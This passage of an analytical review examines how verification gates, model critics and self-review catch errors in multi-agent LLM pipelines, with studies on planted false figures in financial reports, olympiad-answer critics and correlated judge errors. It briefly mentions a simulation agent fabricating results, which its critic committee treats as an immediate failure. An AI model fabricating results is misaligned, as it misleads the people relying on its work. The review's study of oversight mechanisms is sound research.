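The gated system did better, but chance could account for the difference. The 30 runs produced six wrong answers, four from the single agent and two from the gated system. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if the two designs were equally reliable and the six wrong answers fell at random among the 30 runs. Of the 593,775 ways to choose six runs out of 30, 45,150 (7.6%) include at least four from the single agent. A two-sided test also counts results in the other direction that are at least as unlikely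 as the observed one. The only such result is all six wrong answers coming from the gated system, which has a probability of 6.5%. The p-value is therefore about 0.14, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The samples are too small to settle whether the designs are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 26% to 88% for the single agent and from 68% to 99% for the gated system. With twice as many trials and the same percentages, the p-value would have been about 0.014. Even that would have shown only that the gated system is more reliable on this one task. The researchers describe their baselines as "illustrative rather than exhaustive", which is fair.

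The trials are also a weak guide to what the extra accuracy costs, because the researchers report no credits for them. They put the extra delay at two to three times the single agent's time, but 4.2 minutes is 2.1 to 4.2 times as long as a run of one to two minutes. The 4.2-minute figure is also hard to reconcile with their earlier account of the invoice session, which took 12.8 minutes, about 40% of it on retries. A fairer baseline would give the single agent the same amount of time, for example by running it three times and taking the majority answer. If its runs were independent and right 60% of the time, at least two of the three would be right in 65% of cases. That gain is small, but disagreement among the runs would at least warn the user that the answer might be wrong.

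To test self-verification, the researchers took five runs in which the single agent had found the $40 and asked it to "please verify your reconciliation." In three of them it abandoned the right answer. They conclude that self-verification lowers accuracy below 60%. That may be true, but the test started only from right answers, so it couldn't measure how often checking corrects wrong ones. If checking ruined 60% of right answers in general, it would have to correct 90% of the wrong ones to keep accuracy at 60%. That seems unlikely, although five runs are too few to estimate the rate of damage precisely.

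Other research partly supports their conclusion. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models which decided for themselves whether to correct an answer made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Over successive rounds, they flagged more of the wrong answers but recognised fewer of the right ones. Self-checking seems to do less harm when the agent can run tests. Zhang and colleagues compared eight ways of making a coding agent recheck its work before finishing, and the average effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.5 percentage points to a gain of 6.2.

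### When the researchers think it is worth paying

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues argue that in financial analysis a wrong figure can cost far more than the computing that would have prevented it. It can lead to a bad decision, damage trust, or end up in a regulatory filing. They compare the retries with the hours people would otherwise spend tracing an extraction error when the company closes its books. They do not estimate the cost of an error, so the comparison is only qualitative.

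Some of the expense may come from the design of the Isotopes system. When Zhang and colleagues added a separate critic to coding agents, accuracy rose by 3.9 to 9.5 percentage points on average, and the total cost, including the critic and the revisions, was at most 25% higher than without review. They used one inexpensive model as the critic for every agent, while the Isotopes critics run on more capable models. In their main comparison, the critic sent its findings to the agent for revision, without the repeated vetoes used in Isotopes. Designs that rejected the agent's work and told it to keep checking for itself cost 48% to 76% more than the baseline. Software tasks differ from accounting, but the comparison suggests that independent review need not raise costs by 63%.

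Extra agents can also cost money without improving anything when a simpler design already meets every requirement that is checked. In a test on private banking tasks, *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) found that a multi-agent workflow cost 2.64 times as much as a single agent ($5.63 against $2.13). An automatic checker found no violations of the financial and approval rules in the output of either, or in the output of an ordinary program that made no model calls.

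The Isotopes researchers acknowledge that their critics work one after another, so each one adds delay, which could rule the design out for interactive use. Critics that judge separate things could work at the same time, but the researchers leave that to future work. They also warn that the cost becomes significant at high volume, and recommend full review for regulatory filings and board presentations and a lighter path for exploratory questions. Choosing between them requires someone to know in advance how a figure will be used, but a number from an exploratory query can easily end up in a board presentation.

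Users still rejected 7.9% of sessions. The researchers consider this rate tolerable for financial close and regulatory reporting, but not for drug discovery or safety-critical systems. Where the acceptable error rate is below 1%, they advise having a person review every output. Many finance departments would probably hold their regulatory filings to that standard. They would then pay for the critics, the retries and the human reviewer, so the gate would be worth its cost only if it left the reviewer fewer faults to find.

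## Invented figures in a four-agent report pipeline: where checks should stand

The Isotopes sessions can't show where in a pipeline a check does the most good, because nobody knew which drafts were wrong. Singh and Pawar (2026) solved this problem in *The Hallucination Snowball* by planting 346 false figures in a pipeline that writes financial reports. They then compared the pipeline with no check, with one check at the end, and with a check at every handoff.

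The pipeline has four agents. A researcher extracts figures from companies' filings with the US securities regulator. An analyst calculates ratios and yearly changes from the researcher's notes. A writer turns the analysis into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer checks that the report is internally consistent. Only the researcher sees the filings, and each later agent receives only the text from the agent before it.

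The questions came from FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions and expert answers about real filings. Singh and Pawar dropped ten that produced no usable numbers. For each of the other 140, a program altered two or three figures in the researcher's notes. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

### From a false figure to an approved conclusion

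Singh and Pawar use Boeing's cost of goods sold as an example of the problem. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the notes give $71.2 billion. From the wrong figure, the analyst calculates that costs rose 8.3% in a year. The writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chain disruptions. The reviewer, who has no filing to consult, judges the passage well reasoned and approves it.

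An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before. If that earlier figure was right, Boeing's costs fell by about 4%, and the report explains a rise that never happened. To find the mistake, a reader would have to trace the explanation back to the percentage, then the base figure, then the filing.

Singh and Pawar ran two checkers on each agent's output to measure how detection changes along the pipeline. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, looked for suspicious claims without reference data, and a deterministic check compared the numbers in the text with the correct ones.

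| Output checked | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by the program | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's notes | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's prose | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop comes when the analyst turns raw figures into calculations. The reviewer changes little, so the last two rows are similar. Singh and Pawar write that every planted figure was detectable in the researcher's notes, but both checkers missed eight of them there and caught them only later.

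In the final reports, both checkers missed 82 of the planted figures (23.7%). Singh and Pawar count all of these as errors that survived undetected, but some may simply have dropped out of the text. In a later run without checks, 39% of the planted figures were missing from the final report. The fall in detection therefore probably reflects both errors that became harder to detect and errors that disappeared.

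Better models find more of the false figures in the researcher's notes, but not all of them. Four other models found between 51.4% and 87.0%. All four found altered percentages more often than altered dollar amounts, because a cost that is wrong by an eighth can still look plausible. Some models may also remember large companies' published accounts, which would not help with a private client's books. Singh and Pawar do not report how many true figures the models flagged, so it's hard to say how useful any of them would be as a critic.

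Later models in a chain can reduce some errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had up to three models answer a question in turn, each seeing the original question and all earlier answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for unsupported claims fell from 0.42 after the first model to 0.27 after the third. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because the models deleted or spoiled some true claims. These models revised an answer to the same question, while Singh and Pawar's agents turned figures into something new and lost track of where they came from. Losing track of a figure's source probably matters more than the number of agents.

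### What the end check could not do

For the comparison of designs, Singh and Pawar ran the whole pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| | No check | End check | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no surviving planted figure | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Planted figures corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

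All the checks were deterministic. At a handoff, the check marked each false figure it found, added a correction, and passed the text to the next agent. Unlike most stage gates, it did not send the work back for a retry.

The drop from about 60% to 16% is far too large to be chance. The handoff checks differed from the end check in both timing and the power to act. The end check could detect errors but could not correct them or block the report, so in Afoud and Wu's terms it had no authority. Singh and Pawar say that their design isolates the placement of the check, and conclude that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify", but the design also varied the check's authority.

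The end check could not change a report, so it could not lower the survival rate of invented figures. The difference between 60.7% and 58.4% is eight invented figures and must come from variation between runs, because Singh and Pawar in effect measured the unchecked pipeline twice.

A fairer comparison would let the end check reject the report and send it back to the researcher. In the detection experiment, the program flagged 67.1% of the planted figures in the final text. If an end check had blocked or repaired all of those, at most a third would have survived, and fewer if some of the missed ones had already dropped out. The handoff checks might still have done better, but by no more than about 17 percentage points instead of 42. This estimate is uncertain because the two experiments used different models and slightly different tolerances.

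Early checks more clearly reduce the time and model calls needed for repairs. The three handoff checks added about 0.9 seconds in total, while each agent took three to five seconds. Rejecting a finished report would mean running all four agents again, which would take 12 to 20 seconds and four more model calls.

### Why the three rates do not multiply

Singh and Pawar also use their results to predict how many errors will survive a pipeline of any length. They treat a false figure as moving through four states, from raw fact to calculation to narrative to an invisible error. This is a Markov model, in which the chance of the next move depends only on the current state. They take the chance of escaping each gate from the share of planted figures that the gate failed to flag:

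| Gate | Flagged | Share of all 346 | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the researcher | 261 | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| After the analyst | 179 | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| After the writer | 37 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| Any of the three | 266 | 76.9% | 23.1% |

Multiplying the three escape rates gives the predicted survival:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

This predicts that about 37 of the planted figures would survive, but 56 (16.2%) did. Singh and Pawar blame the gap on errors that the gates missed because an agent had rounded or reformatted a number. But the escape rates already include those misses, so the misses can't explain why the product of the rates is too low.

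The main problem is that the gates mostly caught the same errors. The first gate missed 85 figures, and the other two together caught only five of them, leaving 80 that no gate flagged. That is more than twice as many as the model predicts. The product would be right if the second gate had caught 51.7% of the figures the first missed. This is an extreme case of the overlap in Han's calculation, which is unsurprising because all three gates used the same method.

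Fewer than 80 invented figures survived because some dropped out of the text without a gate flagging them. If they dropped out at the same rate as in the unchecked pipeline, about 49 would have remained. The other seven or so that survived would then be figures that a gate flagged but the agents kept.

The 89.3% escape rate is also misleading, because it counts all 346 planted figures, including those no longer in the text. Only 24.6%, about 85 figures, were still in the writer's text, and the third gate flagged 37 of them, or roughly 43% of the errors it could have caught. The rate therefore doesn't show, as Singh and Pawar take it to, that nearly nine in ten errors are beyond recovery once they are part of a narrative. In the detection experiment, where no earlier gate had removed the easy cases, the program flagged 65% of the planted figures at the same point.

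Singh and Pawar recommend investing in the first gate first, because it flagged nearly everything that the three gates caught. But flagging a figure did not always remove it. After the first gate, 70.2% of the planted figures were still in the analyst's output, compared with 92.2% in the unchecked pipeline. The share fell more after the second gate, to 24.6% in the writer's text, compared with 65.9% without checks. The agents may have needed to see a correction twice before they acted on it. No run used the first gate alone, so its value without the others is unknown.

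### What the gates knew

A gate can correct a number only if it has access to the right one. In the detection experiment, the program had FinanceBench's correct answers, the supporting passages from the filings, and the researcher's notes from before the alterations. These notes were in effect an answer key to the planted errors. Singh and Pawar do not separately list the data for the handoff gates. But they describe these gates as the same kind of number matcher, and the gates supplied corrections, so they must have had the true values in some form.

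In ordinary use, the gate has no clean copy of the notes. If a researcher agent misreads a filing, the gate can check the claim only against the filing itself, and it must find which of thousands of numbers the claim refers to. It would probably miss more errors and raise more false alarms than in the experiment, where only one of the 266 interventions rejected a correct figure.

In another test of deterministic checks at handoffs, poor reference data and faulty rules caused the checks to halt correct work. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, ran 522 trials of six simulated workflows, such as hospital triage and insurance claims, and read the records of all 94 runs that the checks halted. The work was correct in 35 of them (37%). Most of these false alarms came from a setting carried over from earlier trials, which made the checks require proof of sources but fail to detect the proof the agents had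 given. In four insurance cases, the agent rightly refused a claim, but the reference data listed a payment as the correct outcome.

If those halts count as failed work, the checked pipeline did worse than the unchecked one in four of the six workflows. The first version of Elina's paper reported gains in all six because some of its scoring programs gave full marks for early halts, whether or not they were justified.

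### Why report quality fell

The average quality score was 3.93 with checks at every handoff, compared with 4.44 with the end check. Singh and Pawar trace most of the drop to 87 of the 266 interventions, in which the next agent removed the false figure but failed to insert the right one, leaving a gap in the report. They suggest putting the correct value directly into the agent's input instead of relying on the agent to follow a note.

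The handoff checks may have lowered quality by less than the 0.51-point drop from the end-check design suggests. The end check changed nothing in the reports, yet they scored 0.28 points higher than those from the unchecked pipeline. Compared with the average of those two designs, the drop is 0.37 points. The scorer also judged only internal consistency, so it did not penalize coherent reports for false figures.

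### When a late check is enough

An early check is most valuable when the next step hides the evidence. In software, the evidence remains available because a program can still run the finished code. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, tested where a coding agent should stop to compare possible actions and choose the best. Comparing actions at every step solved 76.0% of the tasks, at 2.32 times the cost of no checking. Comparing them only at closeout steps, the 4% of steps when the agent was finishing its work, solved 76.6% at 1.29 times the cost. The difference in accuracy is too small to mean much, but the saving is large. Checks at regular intervals did not work as well.

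Zou and colleagues then trained a small model to decide when a comparison was worthwhile. It chose fewer than 4% of the steps and raised the share of solved tasks from 75.5% to 77.2%, at 1.09 times the cost, excluding the cost of running the small model.

### A gap between individually correct steps

Afoud and Wu's pilot shows what can happen when a pipeline checks each step and the final answer but not how the steps fit together. A small model with eight billion parameters answered questions that require four linked facts. For each question it could search 20 paragraphs, most of them irrelevant. There were five questions and 47 runs, of which 37 could be scored:

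| Design | Scored runs | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| No checks, with a planner | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Deterministic checks | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Deterministic checks, with a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Deterministic checks, a planner and model critics | 7 | 4 | 3 |

Without checks, the agent never finished. Ten runs hit a 12-step limit, and another ten without that limit continued until the model provider cut them off. Afoud and Wu warn that the checks may not account for all of the improvement, because the checked designs also blocked repeated identical tool calls, which might have been enough to prevent the endless loops. The eight correct runs also cover only four different questions, and the second pass reproduced the first exactly.

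The deterministic checks rejected work 24 times, and eight of those rejections led to a correction. The model critics rejected intermediate results and answers three times, and one rejection led to a correction. It identified a placeholder that the agent had left in its answer, which Afoud and Wu later checked for with only three lines of code. A model critic also rejected all five plans because they could not guarantee what a search would find. No plan could guarantee that, so the system continued without one.

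This helped, because plans made the results much worse. Of the checked runs, one of the 12 that followed a plan was correct, compared with 12 of the 15 without one. One question asked for the son of an Italian navigator who had explored the east coast of a continent. The plan's second step returned a person's name, but the third step treated that name as a region, asked who had explored its east coast, and wrongly returned James Cook.

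Each result had the right form and appeared in a retrieved paragraph, so it passed every check. A simple program could have detected that the second step produced a person where the third needed a place, but the pilot had no check at that point. The plans also split a budget of 12 actions among several steps, which left few actions for repeating a failed search.

### Reviewing a job before it runs

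For some work, the best place for a gate is just before a step that takes a lot of computing time. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes Paimon, a system that simulates how atoms move in a material. One of its agents writes scripts for LAMMPS, a widely used simulation program. A wrong setting can give plausible but false results without an error message, and the mistake is then visible only in the script. The main test workflow takes about 12 hours on a graphics processor, so an error found afterwards wastes hours of computing.

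A committee of two critics, both running GPT-5, reviews each script before the agent can submit the job. The critics read the full record of the agent's work and vote separately. If either rejects the script, the agent must revise it. A vote of "concern" forces a revision only if both critics cast it. If either critic finds that the agent is fabricating results, the task fails at once. It also fails if the committee still demands changes after its two allotted turns.

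In a task on heat conduction, the agent wrote a correct script 72% of the time without the committee and 95% with it. The most common fault was a missing option that would have corrupted the result while the simulation ran normally. In a harder task, depositing copper on a surface, the committee raised the share of correct scripts from 19% to 34%. The agent often made mistakes there because the relevant rules were on two different pages of the manual. The critics ran on a stronger model than the agent that wrote the scripts, so the gains may come partly from the stronger model.

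The committee also reviews finished work from agents that don't submit simulation jobs. In tests on lithium ions in battery fluids, some runs reached the final analysis and reported a value that was wrong but within a factor of two of the correct one. Adding the committee cut the share of such runs from 17.8% to 7.5%.

In 30 complete runs of that workflow, Paimon delivered four silent errors, meaning plausible results that were wrong or unreliable and carried no warning. A single agent with the same tools and instructions delivered 12, but used only 55% as many GPT-5 output tokens. Park and colleagues caution that a better single agent might be possible. The two designs also differed in ways besides the committee, so the comparison does not isolate the committee's effect.

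### Checks while the model is still reasoning

A gate normally makes the next stage wait for a verdict. *Sherlock* (2025) describes a system that avoids this wait by starting later stages while the check is still running and discarding their work if the check fails. This saves time but wastes computation whenever the critic rejects an output.

*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) applies a similar idea inside a single model's reasoning. As the model works on a mathematics problem, a program checks each completed equation without pausing the model. It tests whether the two sides are equal, trying numbers in place of any variables. If an equation fails, the program deletes everything after it, adds a short note that the line is wrong, and lets the model continue from there. It can do this up to three times per problem.

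They tested three models on 2,700 problems, with five attempts at each:

| Model | Correct without checks | Correct with checks | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 7% |

Each check took about 25 milliseconds or less on an ordinary processor, and deletions removed fewer than 16 tokens from the average answer. A critic that reviews only the finished answer cannot catch a mistake before the model builds on it.

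The program often interrupted answers that would have been right anyway. It intervened in 53% of Qwen3-30B's answers, although the model got only 38% wrong without checks. Some of those interruptions may have caught real slips that the model would have fixed itself, and others may have been false alarms. They seem to have done little harm overall, since accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points among the answers with a flagged equation.

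This kind of check needs no reference data, because the program can test an equation by recalculating it. But the program has no information about the problem, so it cannot detect a wrong method or a false starting point. In the Boeing example, it would accept the 8.3% rise as long as the analyst had done the division correctly.

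## One hundred olympiad problems: which model should review

A program that recalculates equations cannot check whether a solution uses the right method. A model critic can try, but the designer has to choose which model to use. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) compares three critics on the same 100 answers to olympiad mathematics problems.

The problems came from Omni-MATH, a benchmark that sorts competition problems by difficulty. Tanveer chose problems of middling difficulty whose answers were plain numbers, so that a program could grade everything by exact match. The producer, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted each problem once, and every critic judged that same set of solutions without seeing the correct answers. After a rejection, the producer read the critic's comments and made one revision, which became the final answer even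 if it was no better. Unlike a full stage gate, the critic could therefore force a retry but not block a bad result.

Flash-Lite judged its own solutions in the self-review condition. The second critic was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that Tanveer ranks as mid-tier. The third was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which solves almost none of these problems itself.

| | No review | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
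|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 52 | 58 | 64 | 52 |
| Wrong answers rejected (recall) | – | 41 of 48 (85%) | 27 of 48 (56%) | 2 of 48 (4%) |
| Right answers rejected (false rejections) | – | 18 of 52 (35%) | 1 of 52 (2%) | 0 of 52 |

The gain with gpt-oss-20b is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005), because 12 answers changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way. Self-review's gain of six could be due to chance (p = 0.15), and so could the difference between the two critics (p = 0.24). Tanveer therefore does not claim that the other vendor's model leads to better final answers than self-review. The evidence on how the two critics reject work is much stronger.

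### Why the critic with the highest recall helped less

Self-review found 14 more wrong answers than gpt-oss-20b did, but led to fewer repairs:

| Result of the rejection | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer became right (repair) | 9 | 12 |
| Wrong answer became a different wrong answer | 23 | 12 |
| Wrong answer stayed the same | 9 | 3 |
| Right answer stayed the same | 15 | 1 |
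| Right answer became wrong (damage) | 3 | 0 |
| All rejections | 59 | 28 |

Only 15% of self-review's rejections led to a repair, compared with 43% for gpt-oss-20b (p = 0.007). Part of this gap arises because 18 of self-review's 59 rejections were of correct answers, which needed no repair. Among rejected wrong answers, the producer repaired 9 of 41 (22%) after self-review and 12 of 27 (44%) after review by gpt-oss-20b (Fisher's exact test, p of about 0.06). The critics also rejected different sets of wrong answers, so those gpt-oss-20b rejected may have been easier to fix.

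The difference in false rejections is clearer. Self-review rejected 17 right answers that gpt-oss-20b accepted, while gpt-oss-20b rejected none that self-review accepted. In one case, the producer correctly answered 17, but the critic cited a theorem about the nine-point circle and objected that 17 sets of three points would not always give 17 distinct circles. The producer then changed its answer to 7. The weak critic made the opposite mistake when it approved an answer of 6 and praised the calculation, though the correct answer was 133.

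### A stubborn producer can hide a bad critic

Self-review wrongly rejected 18 correct answers but damaged only three, because the producer returned the other 15 unchanged. Each problem has a single correct answer, so if the producer had changed all 18, every one would have become wrong. With the same nine repairs, accuracy would have been 43%, below the 52% without review. Tanveer calls the producer's reluctance to change its answers "revision inertia" and warns that it can make an incompetent critic appear harmless.

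After a rejection by self-review, the producer changed 32 of the 41 wrong answers (78%) but only 3 of the 18 right ones (17%), so the retry offset most of the critic's mistaken rejections. The producer probably worked through each problem again and tended to reach the same result where its first solution had been sound.

A pipeline could easily lose this protection. A more compliant producer would accept more of the bad criticism. A binding gate would send the 15 unchanged answers back to the critic that had rejected them, and each further rejection would give the producer another chance to abandon a right answer. In the small Isotopes trial, an agent asked to verify its work gave up three right answers out of five. Anyone testing a critic should therefore count its false rejections directly, because the number of damaged answers also depends on the producer.

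Stubbornness also does harm when the criticism is right. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested two designs on 4,181 Omni-MATH problems, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in every role. One was a pipeline with a planner, a producer and a reviewer. The other was a discussion in which three agents worked on a shared draft and all had to approve it.

| | Pipeline with a reviewer | Peer discussion |
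|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86% | 64% |
| Correct criticism that changed the answer | 34% | 94% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| Average tokens per problem | 400,351 | 616,499 |

The pipeline's reviewer was more often right, but its correct warnings usually had no effect. Requiring the producer to acknowledge each criticism made the final results worse. Putting the reviewer's guidance directly in the producer's working context helped, but the pipeline was still less accurate than the discussion. The discussion also used about 50% more tokens and differed from the pipeline in other ways, so the response to criticism may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

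### Finding an error and fixing it

In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) also studied what happens after a model doubts an answer. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-nano, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the very small Llama-3.2-1B on school mathematics, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The models either debated in groups of three or reviewed their own answers. No separate critic gave a verdict, so the researchers counted any change of answer as a detected error.

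Between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the method. The highest figure came from Llama-3.2-1B on school mathematics, and the lowest from Gemini 2.5 Flash debating science questions. By the same measure, when Tanveer's producer changed an answer, the new one was wrong 74% of the time after self-review and 50% of the time after review by gpt-oss-20b.

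Review can produce a high rate of wrong revisions without lowering accuracy, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change accuracy. When GPT-4.1 debated competition problems, 84% of its changed answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Nilayam and colleagues think majority voting among the three agents may explain the gain. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to the science questions, a smaller share of the changes were wrong (66%), but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.5%.

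Accuracy could fall in that case only if damage at least matched repairs, which made up a third of the changes. This conflicts with the researchers' statement that under 2% of all changes altered right answers. Their rate combines damage with harmless swaps between wrong answers, but a designer needs separate counts, as Tanveer gives.

Even perfect detection would leave many errors in place. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, had five models from 2024 and early 2025 answer 709 four-choice questions about mathematical reasoning. They then told each model whether its answer was right, without revealing the correct choice. This is like having a critic with 100% recall and no false rejections, but also no comments. The models corrected the following shares of their wrong answers:

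| Model | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 17% |
| Mistral-Large | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% |

A model that dropped its first choice and guessed among the other three would have corrected 33% of its wrong answers. Two of the five models did much worse, and only two did better. Much of the benefit came from the models keeping at least 97% of their right answers when told those were right. Without any signal, none of the five did significantly better by reviewing its own answers than by answering again. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 took only this self-review test, and their accuracy fell by 0.4 and 1.1 percentage points.

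These results suggest that a critic should explain what is wrong when it rejects an answer. After receiving gpt-oss-20b's written comments, Tanveer's producer repaired 44% of the rejected wrong answers, on problems where a random guess would almost never succeed. However, the models and tasks differ, and Tanveer did not test whether the producer could repair some of those answers by trying again without comments.

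### When high recall is worth having

Tanveer concludes that a critic's precision, meaning how often its rejections are justified, should matter more than how many errors it finds. That is sensible for a pipeline that always delivers the revision, but it may be wrong for one that withholds rejected work.

Self-review accepted 41 of the first answers, of which 34 (83%) were right. gpt-oss-20b accepted 72, of which 51 (71%) were right. If a person had handled every rejected answer, users would have received 7 wrong answers with self-review as the gate and 21 with gpt-oss-20b. But self-review would have sent the person 59 cases, compared with 28 for gpt-oss-20b.

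*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that suits this kind of gate. "Verifier gain" is the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the producer's accuracy without review. It estimates how much accuracy would improve if the producer kept drawing new answers until the critic accepted one. On Tanveer's first answers, the gain would be 31 percentage points for self-review, 19 for gpt-oss-20b and 1 for Llama-3.1-8B. The final accuracies rank the three options differently.

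This order is uncertain because 16 of gpt-oss-20b's 100 reviews hit the provider's token limit, and Tanveer counted them as acceptances. Tanveer notes that this can lower measured recall. It can also lower the false rejection rate. Depending on which answers were affected, gpt-oss-20b rejected between 56% and 84% of the wrong answers it finished reviewing, and at most 3% of the right ones. Without the limit, it might have found nearly as many errors as self-review while rejecting far fewer right answers.

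### Cost and limits of the experiment

| | Tokens per problem | Extra tokens per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 668 | – |
| Self-review | 2,207 | 25,600 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3,511 | 23,700 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,353 | No extra correct answers |

The main difference between self-review and review by gpt-oss-20b is that gpt-oss-20b added twice as many correct answers. Both used about the same number of tokens for each additional correct answer. Llama-3.1-8B doubled the token count without changing any answers. Tanveer does not convert tokens into money, and the price of a token varies between models. As in the Isotopes trials, there is no baseline that uses the same number of tokens. 3,511 tokens per problem would have been enough for five solutions by the producer and a majority vote.

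The experiment covers one producer, one critic at each level of ability, one round of revision and 100 problems with numeric answers, which favour number theory and combinatorics over proofs. gpt-oss-20b differs from the producer in vendor and training. It may also differ in mathematical ability, but Tanveer does not report how many of the problems it can solve alone. The title credits the critic's capability, but the results cannot separate the effect of capability from the benefit of using a different model.

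The critics also reviewed incomplete work. In a first run, the token limit cut off 29% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, so Tanveer shortened the input for all three critics and kept only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. The critics could not check the missing steps and might have mistaken them for gaps in the argument, which could have raised self-review's false rejections. The weak critic had mostly returned empty text with the longer input, but it wrote fluent approvals with the shorter one.

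### Self-review or another model

Lu and colleagues compared self-review with review by other models on a much larger scale, using 37 open models and nine benchmarks. Critics from a different model family gave the largest gains and self-review the smallest. The more a critic's own solutions resembled the producer's, the more wrong answers it accepted.

Lu's self-reviewing models were too lenient, as were those in *Verification Mirage*, while Tanveer's was too harsh. The prompt, the shortened input or the particular model could explain the difference. A designer therefore cannot assume that self-review errs in a known direction and adjust the critic's strictness to compensate.

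Lu and colleagues suggest that self-review adds little for newer reasoning models because they already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions by Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for two older families. Critics helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one. Olympiad problems are therefore well suited to a critic, and a pipeline that mostly reports facts may gain less from one.

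A critic from a different vendor does not always outperform the original model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, several models reviewed code, tutorials and presentation scripts written, according to the run logs, by Claude Opus 4.6. Each reviewer's score combined the share of planted errors it found with the share of its warnings that matched a planted error. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3% and the original model, reviewing in a fresh session, scored 28.6%, but the difference was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model, scored 24.0%.

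The original model did better on code (40.7% against 37.2%), and GPT-5.4 did better on tutorials (42.1% against 24.5%). These scores are rough because the program that matched warnings to errors searched for Korean keywords. In the first run, 20 of the original model's 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some of their correct findings.

A critic's ability relative to the producer may matter as much as its vendor. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, the grading overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones. Where the key was wrong, right answers were marked wrong. A critic that judges work by comparing it with its own solution would have the same problem, and could send back good work from a stronger producer.

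### How far models' errors overlap

Because models from different companies share many of their errors, a panel of them provides less evidence than its size suggests.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

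effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The majority vote was no better than the best single judge.

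Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and included many pairs on which people disagree. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable minority readings. But the overlap also appears in other kinds of work:

- Product data: *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shops. They were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. Here the panel did beat every individual judge.
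- Law: In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.
- Forecasting: *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Surprising events push all forecasters the same way, but the usual figure for human forecasters is only 0.1 to 0.3.

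Asking one model repeatedly does not replace a second opinion. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed sets of 50 GPT-4.1 answers, with each set answering one difficult science question. When at least 80% of the answers in a set agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, adding five small open-weight models to six leading ones raised the number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own.

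### What the overlap means for layered critics

These studies mostly combine critics' verdicts by voting, but in layered stage gates, any one critic can usually reject an output. Adding a critic with a veto can raise recall, but it can also add false rejections and cannot remove existing ones.

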